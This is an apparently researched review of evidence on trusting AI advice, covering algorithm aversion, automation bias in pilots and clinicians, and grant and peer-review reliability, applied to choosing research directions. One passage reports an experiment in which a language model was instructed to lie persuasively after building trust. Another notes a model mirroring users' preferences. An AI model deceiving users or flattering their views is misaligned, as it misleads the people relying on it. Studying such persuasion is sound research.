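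The simulated agents could not learn which advisers were good, or notice that an answer was implausible. People can do both, so they have less need to discount all advice. In a small experiment in the next chapter of the thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisers. One adviser was labelled as giving the best advice it could, and the other as one that might sometimes mislead, but both produced advice in the same way. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first adviser and 0.48 if it came from the second. The analysis used data from only 17 people, though an earlier run of the same design had the same results.

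In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan changed the advisers' incentives instead of their labels. Competition between players made dishonest advice more common and advice less influential.

The protective account probably explains part of why people discount advice, but a general habit of discounting can still be wrong for a particular adviser. A weight of 0.39 may be far too high for an AI that has aims of its own, and it is too low for one that is honest and more accurate than the researcher.

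### When the adviser is an algorithm

Earlier experiments on advice from software seem to contradict each other. In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

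*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included making estimates from an image and forecasting how popular songs would be.

Several differences help to reconcile the two findings. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants became averse after watching the algorithm make errors, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants mostly saw only a label saying that the advice came from an algorithm. In the experiments that *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes, aversion disappeared as the AI's past errors got smaller or the human forecaster's got larger. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people compared the algorithm's estimate with their own instead of another person's. Professionals who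 forecast regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

A researcher choosing between H and A resembles the people who resisted algorithms in some ways, being an expert who is comparing the AI's view with their own. The choice also depends partly on taste, and people have tended to prefer friends to algorithms for recommendations of books, films and jokes. But a bad choice of direction takes years to show, so the researcher may never see the AI make one, and seeing the algorithm make mistakes is what put Dietvorst and colleagues' participants off it.

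People also accept algorithms more readily if they have some control over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A researcher who replaces one dataset in the AI's plan for studying A may feel better about the whole plan, although the replacement has no bearing on whether A is the right problem.

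More recent evidence shows less discounting. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to make forecasts about a city's operations. When two AI systems gave recommendations, participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first judgement, which is what equal weighting of the three estimates would give. When participants had to take an extra step to get AI advice, some didn't seek it and others tried and failed, so convenience also affects how much influence an AI has.

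### Repeated conversations with an AI

In all these experiments, the advice was a number or a forecast. Researchers now get advice from AI systems that argue for their recommendations, answer objections and offer more advice the next day. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such advisers over several conversations.

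Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon in a car moves, relative to the car, when the car accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). The questions were deliberately hard, and participants got only about half right, which is no better than guessing.

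Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after every conversation. The adviser was a language model told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one did each half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

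The first three experiments involved 671 undergraduates at one American university and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The fourth involved 386 American adults and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers. The table gives the percentage of people who held the adviser's answer at the end of the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | State of participant before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Adviser always right so far | Adviser half right | Adviser always wrong |
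|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment gives the best evidence about feedback, because the experimenters assigned it at random. It was also a hard test for the adviser, which had to talk people out of a correct answer they were, on average, 95% confident in. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had been helpful and 21% followed the one that had been unhelpful. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance, so being wrong four times in a row did not detectably reduce an adviser's influence.

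The 67% gave up correct answers, but they were not foolish to trust the adviser. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and the adviser had just been right four times out of four. Anyone who knew both facts would have had good reason to follow it. Participants could not tell from its record that the experimenters had told it to argue for a falsehood on the fifth question.

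Participants without feedback could often tell good arguments from bad. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they agreed with the adviser 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But after resisting a false claim, they trusted the adviser no less on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

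People didn't need time to build trust in the AI, either. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI in their very first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. This doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI. They weren't told which kind of adviser they had, though nearly all of those with an AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were also about four times as long, and the human advisers were strangers who often knew little about the question, so a knowledgeable colleague might have done much better.

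The conversation itself probably explains part of the apparent conflict between these results and decades of experiments in which people discounted advice. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the adviser's answer, which is close to what a judge sees in a judge-adviser experiment. Of these participants, 17% switched to that answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. An AI that proposes a research direction can supply as many arguments as the researcher will read, so the 0.39 from the meta-analysis may not predict its influence well.

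Advice may sway people less on questions of value. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, and the winner's decision was carried out. Some participants first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no discussion.

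This is some reassurance about the part of a research choice that depends on priorities, but the AI also gave these people little reason to change. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries. In conversation, it adjusted to the person it was talking to, and the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. A researcher who mentions a preference for H may likewise get their own opinion back, in which case the AI's agreement would add very little evidence.

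### Learning from feedback that rarely comes

Jones and colleagues point out that the feedback in their study was unusually good. In ordinary life, people ask an AI about things they don't know, so they can't easily spot its errors. They may find out late or never how the advice turned out, and the outcome may depend on many other causes. Research directions have all of these problems. A group that chooses two directions a year would take two years to make as many choices as participants made in their first four conversations, and would then have to wait to learn whether the choices were good.

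For the choice of direction, then, a researcher is much closer to the participants without feedback. If the AI has poor research taste, the researcher could follow it for years without finding out. They might reject some directions because the AI's arguments for them are weak, as participants often rejected false answers, but still consider its next proposal just as seriously. A written tally of the AI's claims that turned out to be false would at least make the pattern visible.

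Researchers get quick feedback on the AI's code and cost forecasts, and a good record on these may lead them to trust its choice of problem as well. Jones and colleagues didn't test whether trust extends from one kind of task to another, since their fifth question was of the same general kind as the first four. They also didn't test partial or late feedback, which is what most researchers have.

### How far students can stand in for researchers

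The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to research decisions. The students had no financial reason to be right, had at most five minutes to talk about each question, and could not look anything up. A researcher about to commit six months has good reason to be careful, and can read the papers, run a test and ask colleagues. The experiments also used an adviser told to argue for an assigned answer and to disagree at the end, whereas a commercial AI usually tries to help, and its errors are more scattered. Finally, a choice between H and A has no known correct answer to check against, and the best option may be a third direction that nobody has mentioned.

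Expertise is the hardest difference to judge. Participants who rated themselves as knowing more about a subject answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the adviser, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were better at it. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so we can learn almost nothing about specialists from these experiments. In Logg and colleagues' study, by contrast, professional forecasters trusted an algorithm too little. Clinicians who receive wrong automated advice about patients are a closer comparison to researchers than either group.

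Knowledge did help people tell true claims from false ones. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that when participants were 50% confident, the AI was about equally successful at persuading them of true and false answers. When participants were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the truth. A researcher who knows the field well may therefore catch false claims about what an experiment found or what a method can do. They are less likely to catch a mistaken claim about which of two untried directions will matter more in five years, because they have much less knowledge to check it against.

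## What happens when professionals follow automated advice?

Pilots and doctors have worked with automated advice for decades, and psychologists have studied how these professionals respond when the advice is wrong. Most of the experiments use problems with known answers, so researchers can count how often professionals abandon a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, and how often they reject advice that would have helped them.

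### Automation bias in the cockpit

By the 1990s, airliner computers calculated efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who flew with such systems. They described automation bias as a mental shortcut that leads to two kinds of error: acting on wrong automated advice (commission) and missing a problem because the system did not flag it (omission).

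PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a commission error in a hospital. A patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but the screen of the ward's automated drug cabinet showed 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen disagreed with the patient's medication record, which was correct, but assumed the screen was right and gave the heart drug. By the next morning the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

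Omission errors are harder to observe because the person does nothing. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that counted them. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and several gauges for events that needed a response. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right.

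The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same events and instruments, so general inattention can't explain the difference. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7% of events, compared with 83.7% for those without it. These totals don't show that the aid also caused mistakes that hardly anyone made without it. The students underestimated the aid, thinking that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

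Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals, but the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. A colleague with nothing else to do might have caught more errors. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor putting the word "Verify" on the screen made a detectable difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

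### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain these errors in terms of attention. People with several tasks must divide their attention, and checking a system that is nearly always right seldom reveals a problem, so they check it less. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to check even less. When the system visibly fails, they start checking again, at least for a while.

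This account implies that improving a system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* makes this point about software that warns doctors of prescribing errors. In an experiment with such software, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked the safety of their prescriptions less when they had the software. When the software was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

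People can also look at the right information and still fail to notice that it contradicts the advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites studies in which participants opened enough information to see that the automation was wrong but followed it anyway. So the fact that a researcher has opened every paper an AI cites in favour of direction A is only weak evidence that they have checked the AI's argument.

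Competition for attention does not fully explain automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found the bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was complicated to check. They also warn that few studies tested whether the errors were significantly more common than in a control group. If they are right, a researcher with no other task could still follow bad advice, because few kinds of advice are harder to check than a proposed research direction.

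### What wrong advice does to doctors

*Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields. Goddard also published the review with Roudsari and Wyatt. Most of the studies found that people did better overall with decision support. Goddard pooled four similar medical experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and one on orders for drug infusions. People who saw wrong advice made the wrong decision in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for people who worked without advice. Wrong advice increased this risk by an estimated 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

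Later experiments with radiologists found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the experimenters had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

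| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare correct advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap exists because correct advice helped. As Sánchez notes, 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that even very experienced radiologists can follow wrong suggestions, but it is not good evidence of how often they do so at work.

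Radiologists can also miss what an AI misses. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% alone but 39% with the AI. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but its result is similar to Skitka's finding with students and gauges.

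An AI's explanations may not prevent such errors. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians received image-based explanations of the AI's output, but these did not significantly protect them.

Language models write fluently, which may make errors in their advice harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the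 experimenters had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. This probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the 73.3% is an average over all six cases and only three had errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the affected ones. The course didn't make the physicians immune to wrong recommendations, but all of them had taken it, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped.

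Human advice can mislead professionals too. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

### Did they defer, or make the same mistake?

When a doctor agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis, they may have followed it or reached the same conclusion independently. In Goddard's pooled experiments, automated advice did not cause the 42% of wrong decisions in the control group.

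Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this kind of overlap directly. Thirteen family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced possible diagnoses in every consultation, but displayed them to the physician during the conversation in only some.

When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who couldn't. On these estimates, over two-thirds of the apparent deference would have happened anyway, because the physicians and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. The remaining 17 percentage points may be due to over-reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant.

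A researcher and an AI may also make correlated errors of this kind. If both choose direction A and it turns out badly, colleagues may blame automation bias even though the researcher would have chosen A without the AI.

Goddard tested whether 26 British family doctors could tell good automated advice from bad. Each doctor answered 20 prescribing problems, saw advice that was correct 70% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of all cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%.

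Good advice corrected the doctors more often than bad advice misled them, but they also saw much more good advice. Of the 520 cases, 364 came with correct advice and 156 with wrong advice. Suppose the doctors' first answers were right about half the time in both groups, and that they changed answers only in the direction of the advice. Then correct advice turned about 38% of their wrong answers into right ones, while wrong advice turned about 34% of their right answers into wrong ones. These rough estimates suggest that the doctors could barely tell good advice from bad, and that they benefited mainly because the advice was right more often than they were.

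### When good advice makes no difference

Professionals can also gain too little from an AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers, giving credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

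Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference was −4 to +8 points, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it would have scored far higher by submitting its answers.

Some of the gap may be due to the prompts. The experimenters carefully developed the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own. The scoring also rewarded thorough written reasoning, which a language model can produce much faster than a physician with ten minutes per case. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with them, but the trial did not test these explanations.

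In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, AI did help. The physicians' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. These physicians did not need to write prompts, because suggestions appeared on the screen as they talked. But the comparison was also more favorable to the AI, because the unassisted physicians could not look anything up. The authors' listed affiliations also include the company that makes the assistant.

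People who can't tell good advice from bad will accept some of the bad and reject some of the good. This may explain why physicians trusted a language model too much in Qazi and colleagues' trial and too little in Goh and colleagues'. Warning such people to trust the AI less would prevent some errors and cause others. If the doctors in Goddard's study had ignored the advice, they would have made fewer new mistakes but lost the larger benefit from the correct advice.

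### Dividing the work between people and AI

The best evidence that AI can help professionals comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to inspect. Usually one radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

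Sánchez reports that radiologists in the trial who had AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and had 44% less reading to do. The trial's final analysis, from 2026, also counted cancers that were found between screenings. Their number would have risen if radiologists had been missing what the AI missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so the AI-supported system was at least no worse. It detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the usual system, and was no more likely to raise a false alarm in healthy women.

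A trial of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, had a similar result. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths during the procedure, compared with 40.4% without it.

Sánchez suggests that these systems helped because their advice was easy to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram in a few seconds, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it by giving the same doctors the same information in both forms. The Swedish system also changed who read which mammograms, and its designers decided in advance how much the AI's score would count, so its success is not evidence that radiologists are good at judging AI advice.

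Wrong advice doesn't always lead to harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an assessment of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found that the model gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. But the model fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failed about as often with the model as without it.

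### Does experience protect people?

Experience seems to reduce automation bias, though not reliably. When the automated suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced radiologists did, but they still got over half wrong.

Experience gave stronger protection in a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers assessed scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. In some scans, the AI had flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the false alarm. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage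 comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers could partly be luck.

In Goddard's study, less experienced doctors changed their answers more often after seeing advice, but they were no more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, though there were few such changes to analyse. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed a much larger body of work and concluded that both novices and experts are susceptible.

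Expertise probably protects people most when they can check the advice against something they have learned to recognise. A specialist who has looked at thousands of blood vessels can recognise a harmless variation whatever the AI has flagged. Grading how suspicious a mammogram looks takes more judgement, and experience helped less there.

### Losing the skill to work without it

A person who defers to a system every day may become worse at doing the task without it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The automatic system received faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, who let the aircraft stall. The accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying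 at high altitude among the contributing causes. Guidelines now recommend that pilots practise flying manually.

The crash is better evidence that the crew lacked a skill than that they had lost one, because they had never practised it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* mentions a related worry that younger pilots, who had learned to fly with automation, lacked the skill and confidence to fly without it. A senior colleague called them "children of the magenta line", after the coloured route on their displays.

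Judgement seems to be vulnerable too. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports on a study by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking skills they need to adapt to unexpected situations.

In medicine, Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of those performed in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those performed in the three months after.

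A drop of six points in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, because these doctors had years of experience. But nobody assigned the procedures at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have something to find. The doctors could also have become less attentive without AI to prompt them, while losing none of their ability. One before-and-after study can't show which of these happened.

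*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises the possibility that people whose skill declines may not realise it. A clinic can count the adenomas an endoscopist finds, but there is no comparable measure for a researcher who has let an AI choose their last four directions. For new researchers, the more likely problem is that they may never develop research taste, much as the senior pilot feared for new pilots.

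### How far this applies to research directions

Suppose the researcher asks the AI what could go wrong with direction A, and it lists five risks but leaves out the noisy internal signals that ruined the group's earlier attempt. The results from Skitka's students and the British breast-screening readers suggest that the researcher could be less likely to think of this problem than if they had never asked. If they do remember the failed attempt, they could still make the nurse's mistake and believe the list.

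The AI's case for A is also much more like a language model's diagnosis than a mark on a mammogram. To check whether A is the better direction, the researcher has to do most of the thinking needed to choose a direction.

Parasuraman and Manzey's account suggests that a visible failure makes people start checking again, but a researcher may wait years for one. Even frequent failures can go unnoticed if each person sees only a few cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial system that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that investigators examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the system had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Individual doctors could not see this from their own patients. A researcher who has received four recommended directions from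 an AI is in an even weaker position, because the doctors at least found out which of their patients had sepsis.

The percentages from the clinical experiments don't apply to choosing a research direction. A mammogram has a correct rating, so an experimenter can plant a wrong one and count how many radiologists accept it. An experimenter can't do that with a choice between A and H. Following a poor recommendation might do little harm if both directions are worth pursuing, or it might lose the group its only chance at an important result. The experimenters also chose error rates of 30% or 50%, but nobody knows how often an AI's recommendations are bad.

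The clinicians also had far more practice at reading scans than researchers get at choosing directions. A senior radiologist has read thousands of scans and learned the outcomes of many of them, while a senior researcher may have chosen 20 directions, often without learning whether another would have been better. Even if experience protects experts from false alarms on brain scans, it may protect researchers less when an AI recommends the wrong problem.

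The researcher's biggest advantage over the people in these studies is time. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had about 12 minutes per case, and the students in Skitka's had seconds. A researcher about to commit six months to a direction can spend two weeks deciding.

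## Can people recognise a promising research direction before the work is done?

Two weeks of deliberation help only if people can tell good directions from bad ones in advance. How much weight the AI's view deserves also depends on the accuracy of the researcher's own view, which the earlier example assumed to be 60%. Evidence from grant reviewers, conference committees and AI researchers suggests that people can often recognise weak work, but may do only slightly better than chance when choosing among options that all look reasonable.

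### What makes a direction good

A direction's value depends on its chance of success, its importance if it succeeds, its cost, and what other people will do anyway. A simple formula combines them:

value = p × V × (1 − s) − c

Here *p* is the probability of success, *V* is the benefit if it succeeds, *s* is the share of that benefit that other groups would produce anyway, and *c* is the cost in the same units as *V*.

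Suppose H has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 10, but several other groups already monitor written reasoning, so *s* is 0.7. A has a 15% chance of producing a benefit of 40, and *s* is 0.3. Each costs 1. H is then worth 0.8 and A is worth 3.2. But A is worth more than H only if its benefit is above about 17, so someone who thinks 40 is far too high could reasonably choose H.

A group can check its estimates of cost within months. It can also check its estimates of the chance of success if it writes down beforehand what will count as success. One outcome is weak evidence of whether those estimates are accurate, but if the group gives 20 directions an accurate 30% chance each, about six should succeed.

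Predictions about what other groups will do are harder to score. A group can check whether anyone else took up the directions it turned down, but not whether others would have taken up the one it chose, because its own papers influence what they work on.

Importance is the hardest to learn to estimate. Citations and later use provide some evidence, but it arrives late, and when a direction fails, researchers never find out how much its success would have mattered. Importance also depends partly on the researcher's priorities, which citation counts can't settle. In the example, the choice depends on A's importance.

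### When to trust a researcher's intuition

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that the situation must have regular patterns, so that what the expert notices predicts what will happen, and that the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not, even though they may feel just as confident.

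Some research judgements meet the conditions well. A researcher who suspects a bug usually finds out the same day whether they were right, and will have had thousands of these suspicions by mid-career. Judgements about whether a surprising result is an artefact take a little longer to check but still offer plenty of practice. Predictions about whether a new method will beat an old one meet the conditions less well, since the answer may take weeks and each case differs from the last.

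Choosing a research direction meets neither condition well. Feedback is rare and late, and the patterns may not last. A rule of thumb learned from small language models in 2022 could be wrong for the models of 2026.

Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, without noticing where their skill ends. A reputation for excellent experiments is therefore weak evidence of skill at choosing problems. If our researcher has a hunch that A's signals will be too noisy to measure, they should trust it more than a hunch that A doesn't matter.

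### Do grant reviewers agree?

Grant review is the closest large-scale counterpart to choosing a research direction, because experts judge a plan before anyone does the work. If reviewers can recognise promising plans, they should give the same plan similar scores.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

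Discussing grant applications led reviewers on the same panel to agree more, but different panels still did not agree with each other. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. So if colleagues discuss H and A until everyone prefers H, their consensus may be much weaker evidence for H than it feels.

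Agreement would be low if all the applications were about equally good. But another experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, also found low agreement, even though the NIH had turned down half of the proposals.

The largest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It estimated that only 18% to 29% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores reflected differences between applications. Averaging the scores of 8 to 14 reviewers per application would raise that share to 75%, a common standard for good reliability. Reviewers the funders picked for their subject knowledge disagreed somewhat more than general panel members.

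Hesselberg and colleagues point out that some disagreement is useful because reviewers with different expertise notice different things. Averaging their scores makes use of this. A researcher deciding alone has only one opinion, and on these figures most of the variation in individual reviewers' scores has little to do with the application.

Reviewers agree more often about poor applications than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for poorer applications but only 33–35% for top-scoring ones. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since two reviewers will often reject the same application if most applications miss the cut-off.

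One exception to the general pattern is a large European research programme, where *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement between reviewers even before they had discussed the proposals. But scores in that programme were generally high, and reviewers who give nearly everything a high mark can agree closely without being able to pick out the best proposals.

### Do grant scores predict results?

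Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, so a better test is whether their scores predicted how the projects turned out. An analysis of 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 compared applicants with similar track records, institutions and fields. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, produced 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. Reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

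*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data for only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20 percentiles. Applications outside this range rarely get funded today. Within the range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had used the scores to fund half of these projects, it would have funded 58% of those that ended up in the top half for citations, compared with 50% by lottery. Of the projects with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

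The two analyses are compatible. A small average advantage is valuable to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but it gives little guidance to someone choosing one. Grants in the best two percentiles earned more citations than the rest, whereas percentile scores from 3 to 20 hardly distinguished between projects. Reviewers may be able to recognise the occasional outstanding proposal, even if they can't rank the good ones.

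Both analyses leave out the projects the NIH rejected, so neither shows whether reviewers were right to reject them. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance, because fashionable topics attract more of them.

### Two committees, the same papers

Conference reviewers have an easier task because they can see a finished paper's results. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has twice tested how consistently its reviewers judge papers by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

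In 2014, the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203, or 23%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

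The disagreement rate falls to 16% after allowing for borderline papers, where a committee said its decision could have gone the other way. But the committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers to highlight and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Choosing a single direction from a long list is more like picking highlights than deciding which papers are acceptable.

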